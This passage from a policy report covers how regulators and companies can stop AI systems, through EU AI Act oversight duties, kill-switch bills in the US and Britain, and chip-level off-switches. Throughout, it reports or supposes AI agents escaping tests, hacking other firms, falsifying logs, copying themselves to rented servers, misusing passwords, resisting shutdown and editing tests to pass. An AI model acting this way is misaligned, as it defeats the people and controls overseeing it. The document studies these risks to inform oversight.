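| Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and national authorities' power to order systems off the market | August 2, 2026 |
| Stop button, human overseer and duty to suspend, for listed uses such as hiring and infrastructure | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
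| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

National authorities therefore gained their enforcement powers before most of the rules they are meant to enforce took effect. For now, they can enforce little more than the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. An AI system in a power grid that has no stop button, for example, does not yet breach the Act.

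The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring system sold in November 2027 without a stop button could therefore stay in use indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### One system, from design to a stop

Suppose a town's heating company buys an AI system in 2028 that reads the pressure and temperature in the hot-water pipes under the streets, and opens and closes valves to keep the pipes from bursting. The system would probably count as high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of heating.

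The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of this rule, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, overrule it, and halt it "in a safe state" through a stop button or a similar procedure. The developer can build these measures into the system or tell the deployer what to put in place.

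The Act does not define a safe state. If the button cut power to every valve on a freezing night, a pipe might burst or a hospital might go cold. A better design would hold each valve in position while staff take over by hand. Perez complains that provisions like this one also rarely specify who may stop the system and when, what should happen if it evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

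For most of the listed uses, including this one, the developer assesses its own compliance, so no outside inspector has to test the button before the system goes on sale. The Act therefore does little to secure one of the main attractions of the control-first view, a stop that inspectors can test before anything goes wrong.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the heating company must then choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

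If a faulty sensor reports that a main pipe is overheating and an AI system starts closing the valves that feed a hospital, the operator on duty can press the stop button immediately. If the company using the system has reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the company must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The developer must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it believes breaks the rules.

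The developer must also report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the heating failure would probably not qualify if engineers could restore the supply. The authority has 7 days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

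If the company keeps using the system, the authority can investigate. It can demand the developer's documentation and training data, and the source code if those prove insufficient. If it finds a breach, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the order is issued, though the authority can skip this step in an emergency. These two periods alone could last five weeks. If the company still does nothing, the authority must itself ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

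The difference between withdrawal and recall matters a great deal to the hospital. Under the Act, withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers, so the heating company could keep running its copy. A recall can include taking the system out of service or disabling it.

The authority's order takes effect in its own country while other member states consider it. They have three months to object, and if one does, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification whether the order was justified. If the Commission finds that it was, every member state must restrict the system too.

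Even if a high-risk system complies with the Act, an authority must require the company to remove any danger the system poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority can also take a system off the market for persistent paperwork failures, such as a missing CE marking, the label a developer uses to declare that its product meets EU rules.

The authority can give orders and impose fines, but it can never halt the system itself. Someone at the heating company or the developer has to do that. This is sensible when the company cooperates, because its engineers know which valves they can safely close and a distant official does not. But if the company refuses to stop the system, or cannot, the Act gives the authority no technical means to do so.

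### Agents and general-purpose models

Many AI agents will never have to meet these requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on how much it can do without supervision.

They give the example of an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. In the first version, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, so the Act would not require a stop button. The losses were trivial, but an agent with the same freedom and a larger budget could do more damage and still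 not count as high-risk.

The rules on general-purpose models partly fill this gap. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern.

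A large developer that does not comply with such a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so the power is stronger than the word suggests. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding, but it doesn't have to.

The power mainly concerns the European market, so a developer could keep using a withdrawn model in its California offices. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

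The 2026 amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that run on a model built by the same company. The AI Office would generally supervise OpenAI's own agents, while a national authority would supervise a bank's agent that runs on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve its records, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company disobeys an order. Daily penalties could be more useful than a single fine against a rich company that keeps a dangerous system running.

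Critical infrastructure is an exception, so a national authority would supervise the heating system no matter who built it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents strain this division of responsibility and could delay intervention. If the bank's agent begins misusing passwords, the national authority can investigate the bank, but it may need information about the model that only OpenAI holds. It can ask the AI Office to obtain this information, but the Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, which is fast enough for an investigation but much too slow to stop an agent.

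### What the Code of Practice adds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must set out in advance how much risk they would accept, and test both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. If the risk is unacceptable, they must take further precautions, which may include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

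These commitments are mainly about whether a company should go ahead with a model. They do not require it to be able to halt a running agent within a set time. Companies also set their own limits on acceptable risk, which is one reason Gardhouse and colleagues fear that the Act's reliance on self-regulation could weaken the rules for agents.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 counted as such a breach, the report would have been due on July 10, leaving officials only about a day to act before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

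### The Commission's first cases

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent these requests and was still assessing the replies.

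Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. OpenAI has a strong argument that the exemption applies, because it had never released the main model in its attack.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory. The phrase would be hard to apply to OpenAI's test, which became a real attack only because its containment failed.

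The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans suggested that the companies might have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may arise from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Anthropic may be more exposed than OpenAI, because one of its attacks involved Claude Opus 4.7. If that model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, the exemption for testing before release would not apply.

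The companies could also object to the timing. Their duties had applied since August 2025, at least for newer models, but the Commission did not gain the power to impose fines until a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

If the Commission does have jurisdiction, it could make a company's commitments binding, such as a promise to pause a test whenever an agent crosses a security boundary. This might be more useful than a fine, and it would address what went wrong at OpenAI without anyone having to prove a crime. But if a court decides that the exemption covers these tests, the EU will have detailed rules for stopping products and very little control over the laboratories where the most dangerous agents may first appear.

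### Can a human overseer do the job?

The stop button in the heating example is useful only if the operator uses it well. In a 2022 study, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also found that such policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and avoid responsibility for it.

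One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without. Those with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring task, they did worse than those without it.

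Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it, but an overseer who is aware of it may still lack time to check every decision. Suppose the heating system adjusts a valve 1,200 times in an eight-hour shift, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. The operator would need ten hours to check everything. If one adjustment in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator would see a dangerous one only about once every eight shifts and would spend the rest of the time watching correct adjustments.

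Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to keep up over time, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies.

They argue that AI agents create a deeper problem. Their example is an agent that answers a research leader's email, handling dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses most of the agent's benefit. If she reviews only a weekly summary, it may be too late to take back a confidential result that the agent sent to a journalist. Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together.

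### Blaming the person at the button

A weak overseer can still be useful to the company as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a human operator can absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

In the heating example, the operator had an average of 24 seconds per adjustment. If the hospital lost its heating and a patient died, the logs would record that someone with a stop button had watched it happen, but might not record that the company had left one person to do an impossible job. The operator had a button but not enough time, and so would not meet Sachoulidou's test for blaming someone who did not step in. The company that set up the job would be a more suitable defendant.

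Baum and colleagues would place responsibility earlier, on whoever sets the agent's rules. They think this person should have to explain and justify what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This duty is moral, and they do not propose criminal liability.

They also distinguish several points at which such rules can fail. The research leader might forget to tell the agent that some results are confidential. The agent might turn her instruction into a search for the word "confidential" and miss an unlabelled chart. It might also understand the rule and break it anyway. Finally, she might never read the logs that would have revealed the mistake. She is clearly to blame if she forgot the instruction or didn't read the logs. The agent's developer may be to blame for the other two failures.

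### What better oversight would require

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these examples show oversight done badly, not that oversight itself fails. The Act requires the heating company to give its operators the necessary training, authority and support, and a company that asks someone to do ten hours of checking in an eight-hour shift has arguably broken that rule.

When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they would both miss only 4% of them. But if both defer to the machine, they may make the same mistakes, and the second check would add much less. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border authorities, whose mistakes may lead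 to an arrest or a deportation.

Baum and colleagues' main answer is to do much of the oversight before the agent acts. The research leader would tell the agent what it may send, to whom, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and improve the rules. The heating company could let its system make small adjustments freely but require an operator's approval before it closes any valve that feeds a hospital. If the operator had five requests to review each shift instead of 1,200 adjustments, they could consider each one properly.

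This is a more realistic plan for agents, and the authors argue that it is compatible with Article 14. But it depends on the company anticipating the dangerous cases, and on the agent following the rules and keeping accurate logs. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified log entries. A limit outside the agent's control, such as a lock on the hospital's valves that only an operator can open, would be safer than an instruction.

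Operators also need the authority to stop the system. An operator who expects trouble for every unnecessary stop may let the system run even after a real alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. The heating company could tell staff in writing that it will not punish anyone for a stop made in good faith.

Regulators could test human oversight with drills. In a simulation, an inspector could secretly feed the heating system a false sensor reading, then time how long the operators take to notice it and bring the system to a safe state. Repeating the drill late in a night shift would be a better test than reading the company's training certificates. Green similarly thinks governments should show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

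### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws are shorter, and in some ways more direct.

| Country | Who can act | What they can require | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The head of a central government agency | An emergency shutdown | To prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body |
| Vietnam | The competent state authority | Suspension, withdrawal or reassessment of a system | After a serious incident, if necessary |
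| China | The internet regulator and other responsible agencies | Suspension of a generative AI service | If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious |

South Korea's provision comes closest to a public emergency stop. Perez notes that its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. An agency head can ask companies that develop, use or provide the technology to shut it down, and they must comply unless they have a legitimate reason to refuse. The science ministry can also set minimum safety measures, including ways of stopping a system from outside.

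The trigger is clear and suitably serious. In the heating example, a Korean official could act as soon as the hospital's patients were in danger, without first finding that anyone had broken a rule. But the official would depend on the company to carry out the shutdown, and they might disagree about what counts as a legitimate reason while the hospital got colder. The provision would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which threatened computers and data rather than anyone's life or body.

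South Korea also has a newer and broader AI law, which took effect in January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a policy that combines regulation with support for development. Under the law, the science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. This power requires a breach, so it complements the emergency shutdown, which is triggered by danger.

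Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Under Article 12, the developer and provider must urgently repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report what happened. Officials can then require a suspension, withdrawal or reassessment if necessary. The reassessment power is useful because officials can demand one before a system returns. But Article 12 applies only after a serious incident, so an official who learns that an agent has repeatedly tried to escape from a test may have to rely on other powers.

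China's suspension power is mainly a sanction for breaking the rules. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must stop generating illegal content when they discover it, fix the cause and report it. They must also restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. If a company breaks the measures and no other law sets the penalty, officials can warn it and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service.

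Chinese officials can act more directly against services from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it, such as blocking access from within China. This does not require the foreign company's cooperation, but the system continues to run everywhere else. Officials could also use this power to block a service for political reasons, since the rules prohibit content that undermines state power as well as content that endangers people.

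The Chinese measures have a gap similar to the EU's research exemption. They do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory's internal test of hacking agents. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but China has continued to regulate AI through narrower rules and existing laws on data and cybersecurity. A general law could extend the power to suspend services so that it also covers agents a company runs only for itself.

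## Kill-switch bills in the United States and Britain

A kill-switch bill can require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, give public authorities the power to order a shutdown, or do both. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with only the requirement, and the governor vetoed it. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress proposed both the requirement and the power. In Britain, an MP proposed giving public authorities a power over data centres.

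### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting the model's training, the model itself, and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. This condition would have helped companies that publish models for download, since they cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

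The developer also had to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company used the model to balance its grid, for example, a sudden shutdown could cause a blackout, so the developer would have good reason to warn the company first. But the bill did not specify whether the danger from the model or the danger of a blackout should take priority if there was no time for a warning.

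Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's machines, giving a second company a way to force a shutdown. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly; the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

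### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The draft that Lieu published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop
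- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes a lawyer at Reed Smith who calls the bill's revenue threshold very high and expects few companies to reach it. This should reassure businesses that merely use AI. But because only the previous year's revenue counts, a new developer could sell a very capable model for months before the bill covered it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap when updating the bill's definitions, which the Secretary must do within 90 days and then every year.

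A covered company would have to be able to stop running its model, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The power company, for example, could keep balancing its grid with an earlier version. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention training, although OpenAI eventually had to halt both training and use in July.

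The bill does not itself require a company to show before an emergency that it can stop its system. Officials could investigate and demand documents, but they would have to check that a system had stopped only after ordering the stop. The standards for shutting down a system would be voluntary, and their publication deadline is three months after the deadline for the binding rule. Unless the Secretary adds regular tests, the bill therefore leaves out much of what makes the control-first view attractive.

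The bill deals better with companies' fear of disclosure. A company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not broken the law, and officials must consider voluntary disclosure when they set a fine. Information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But a company could run a powerful model for nearly a month after learning that its kill switch did not work, without breaking the law.

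### When officials could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
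- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second requires any harm. In the case of Larkfield's spoiled vaccines, officials could have acted as soon as the agent pursued a goal of its own, if its developer was large enough for the bill to cover. But they could not act on a risk alone, although the sponsors' description of the bill might suggest that they could.

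The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cyber security agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for orders, so a company that lost its appeal would depend on the Secretary to lift the order.

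The penalties are civil. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an order. Even the higher fine may be too small on its own. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could defy a shutdown order, pay the fine and still keep $35 million a day in revenue. The Secretary could, however, refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction, and executives who disobeyed it would risk much more than a fine.

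The sponsors say the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's text does not fit either case neatly. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Officials could reply that the agents had left the test before they entered another company's computers. But the bill is also aimed at systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

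The Fable case involved people misusing a model, which none of the first three kinds of incident covers. The fourth might, because a model that helps a hacker is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But on that reading, almost any successful jailbreak would be grounds for an order.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

H.R. 9917 had at least eleven cosponsors by October 5, including Moran and one other Republican, according to PolicyRisk, which lists no recorded votes on the bill. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24 to make developers install a kill switch. Another kill-switch bill, S. 5417, is in the Senate.

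Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, also tried to speed a kill-switch bill through the Senate in September, but the Senate blocked the attempt (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). By then, Congress had almost no time left to act before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Like Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence, these bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

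Senate negotiators have meanwhile drafted a broader bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end California's plans.

Newsom revived those plans on September 18, two years after his veto. His executive order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend how the law could require one, along with independent checks on companies' safety plans and wider reporting of incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

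The agencies' report, published on November 18, recommends that companies develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down, and that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

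Both features improve on H.R. 9917. A demonstration gives inspectors something to check before an emergency. Waiting for a refusal makes political misuse harder, because a company can usually avoid an order by dealing with the problem itself. But a company may do too little without refusing, as OpenAI did when it resumed its tests in early July. The state would need the power to treat an inadequate response as a refusal.

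The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is about how long OpenAI took to resume those tests. H.R. 9917 keeps the 15-day deadline.

None of this is law yet. California legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in the same week as the report, to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks.

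### Britain's data centre amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. Unlike the American bills, the amendment would work even if the company that built the AI refused to cooperate or had lost control of it, because the order would go to the data centre's operator.

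The government rejected the amendment. Its bill already contains a power to give binding directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk. A direction can be narrower than a shutdown, for example by requiring a data centre to disconnect one customer. A second power might therefore add little except a more drastic option. Shutting down a data centre to stop an AI agent could also disrupt hospital records and card payments, which the same data centre may handle.

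Sobel's supporters could answer that a general power is a poor substitute for a plan. If an AI system spread through a data centre and nobody could tell which machines it was using, officials would have to decide within hours whether to close the whole site. Rules written in advance could specify who makes that decision, how the operator keeps hospitals running, and when the site may reopen. But Parliament could write such rules for the existing power too, so the case for planning is stronger than the case for a separate power.

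### Levels of intervention

A data centre is one of several places where someone can stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into levels, from the physical equipment that runs a system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with technical control over the stop, which is not always the company that built the AI. Most levels offer both narrow and broad stops.

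Applied to a typical commercial agent, their approach gives roughly the following options.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What else the broad stop would halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer or hosting company | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Every product built on that model |
| The agent's software and passwords | The deployer | Cancel one password | Close the agent's software | The deployer's ordinary work that depends on the agent |
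| Network | Internet and network companies | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Unrelated websites and services at those addresses |
| Chips and buildings | The cloud company or data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut off the whole data centre | All other customers' work in the building |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block that person's account. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, several companies may have to act together, and a broader stop may be justified. Feldgoise and colleagues say that anyone ordering a stop needs to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that the measure worked.

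H.R. 9917 deals mainly with the first row of the table. Unlike SB 1047, it has no specific provisions for companies that only rent out computers. This omission matters when an agent moves to rented computers.

### One agent in two countries

Suppose Larkfield, a British company, gives its AI purchasing agent the new job of keeping machine parts in stock. The agent's software runs on a rented server in Virginia and uses a model hosted by a laboratory in California. The agent learns that the server will be down for maintenance over the weekend, so it uses Larkfield's payment card to rent a second server near London and installs a copy of its software there. Both copies then start logging in to suppliers' systems with passwords from old emails.

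If both copies use the Californian model through Larkfield's account, the laboratory can stop them from making new decisions by suspending that account. This also stops any other Larkfield service on the account, such as its customer chatbot, but orders the agent has already placed still go through. If H.R. 9917 covers the laboratory and the laboratory refuses, the Secretary could order the suspension, because the agent has pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

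Now suppose the London copy has downloaded a different model and runs it on its own rented server. Suspending the account would stop only the copy in Virginia, and stopping both would require several companies to act.

| Who acts | What they do | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield and its bank | Cancel the payment card and the agent's passwords | No order needed, since Larkfield can ask |
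| The Californian laboratory | Suspends Larkfield's account | The Homeland Security Secretary, under H.R. 9917 |
| The American cloud company | Freezes the Virginia server and saves a copy as evidence | Probably an American court |
| The British cloud company | Does the same with the London server | A British court, or possibly a minister if national security is at risk |

Larkfield should cancel the card first, so that neither copy can rent another server. The two cloud companies should then freeze their servers at the same time. If the American company takes an hour and the British one takes a day, the London copy has another 23 hours to find somewhere else to run. Afterwards, someone has to check the suppliers' logs for new logins and confirm that the old passwords no longer work.

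The American Secretary could not give orders to the British cloud company, because H.R. 9917's emergency orders apply only to covered companies. The bill would allow investigations abroad where the law permits them. Larkfield could probably stop both servers fastest by calling the two cloud companies, since it is paying for the servers. Some businesses already put kill-switch terms into their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget. Larkfield's contracts could also require each cloud company to answer such a call at any hour.

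Sobel's amendment would let a British minister close the data centre instead. If the data centre contained 20,000 servers, the order would stop 19,999 that had nothing to do with Larkfield. The order would be hard to defend while the operator could identify the right server, but much easier to defend if the agent had broken into thousands of them.

### Unclear triggers and political misuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly answers the first question by naming the Secretary. It answers the second only in general terms, listing possible measures and requiring officials to choose a proportionate one.

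The draft's answer to the third question is its weakest. If a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a faulty program and the agent edits the test so that the program appears to pass, that is a loss-of-control scenario under the draft, because the agent has pursued a goal nobody intended. Such behaviour is common and usually harmless. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over it, but officials would still have a legal basis for some kind of order against almost any large developer. Congress could fix this by requiring that the conduct create a serious danger.

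A loose trigger also makes political misuse easier, although the Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a commentary republished by a Baltimore radio station, therefore exaggerates when its headline warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The sponsors can also say that the government has already shown it can stop a model without these safeguards. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", which would be an improvement on the June directive.

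But the process is weaker than it looks. The two officials the Secretary must consult usually serve the same president, and the report to Congress has no deadline. The draft does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, and the company could lose a week of business before it gets an answer to its first appeal.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the duty on companies is popular, but it does not show that voters would trust a particular official with the power to use that capability.

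### Collateral damage

The sponsors answer fears of disruption mainly by pointing to the bill's graduated response, which ranges from slowing a system to shutting it down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies with reliable controls will be able to release agents faster and sell them for more demanding work.

The comparison works for the company's own ability to stop its system, which customers may well pay for. It works less well for a government order because a bank that depends on a model, unlike a driver deciding when to brake, cannot choose when the Secretary will order the developer to switch the model off.

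The draft also protects infrastructure less than the sponsors' description suggests. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an emergency order only has to suit the nature and immediacy of the incident. The section on emergency orders does not mention the damage that stopping a model could do. An official could quickly shut down a dangerous model that a power company was using to balance its grid and still comply with the text. A simple fix would be to add the harm from stopping the model to the test for an order.

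### Systems that resist and models anyone can download

A capable system may also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. The bill treats such behaviour as a reason for an order. However, the order would go to the company whose switch had just failed, so to be useful it would also have to reach a cloud company or a network operator.

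Downloadable models are harder to shut down. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it. H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside it. The Secretary could extend the definition, since the bill lists how a company makes its weights available as one factor to consider. Even then, the developer could not stop every copy if ordered to. If 1,000 organisations had downloaded the model and 95% of them agreed to delete it, 50 would still have it.

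Officials could instead require testing before a developer publishes a very capable model, because a mistake at that point is almost impossible to reverse. But this would hinder defenders, who use downloadable models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which supports H.R. 9917, calls the bill a great step but says addressing the danger of superintelligence will take more work. For downloadable models, much of that work would concern computing power. The most capable models need many expensive chips, so most people who download one have to rent the machines to run it. The companies that own those machines can still cut off a copy after its developer has lost control, if they can tell what their customers are running.

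## Off-switches built into AI chips

Some engineers propose AI chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run, so that shutting off a dangerous model would not depend on cloud companies. Nobody has yet built a working prototype. Congress is close to passing a much milder measure that would require exporters to check that their AI chips have not ended up in the wrong country.

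*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons to regulate computing power rather than data or finished models. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, sellers can deny chips to a particular buyer, and officials can measure how much computing a chip does. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors, with Samsung and Intel its only competitors. A rule that bound a handful of companies could therefore cover most of the world's supply of these chips.

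Halting the chips also does not require the model's cooperation. A model can act only while chips run its computations, so an agent that ignores a shutdown command still stops when its chips do.

### How a chip would check its permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block works as a dead man's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressing, so the chip stops when it receives no signal. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building.

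Renewing permission takes five steps:

1. Each block generates a long random number, called a nonce, which it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce and sends back the result, called a licence.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine and matches the nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its stored allowance.
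5. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

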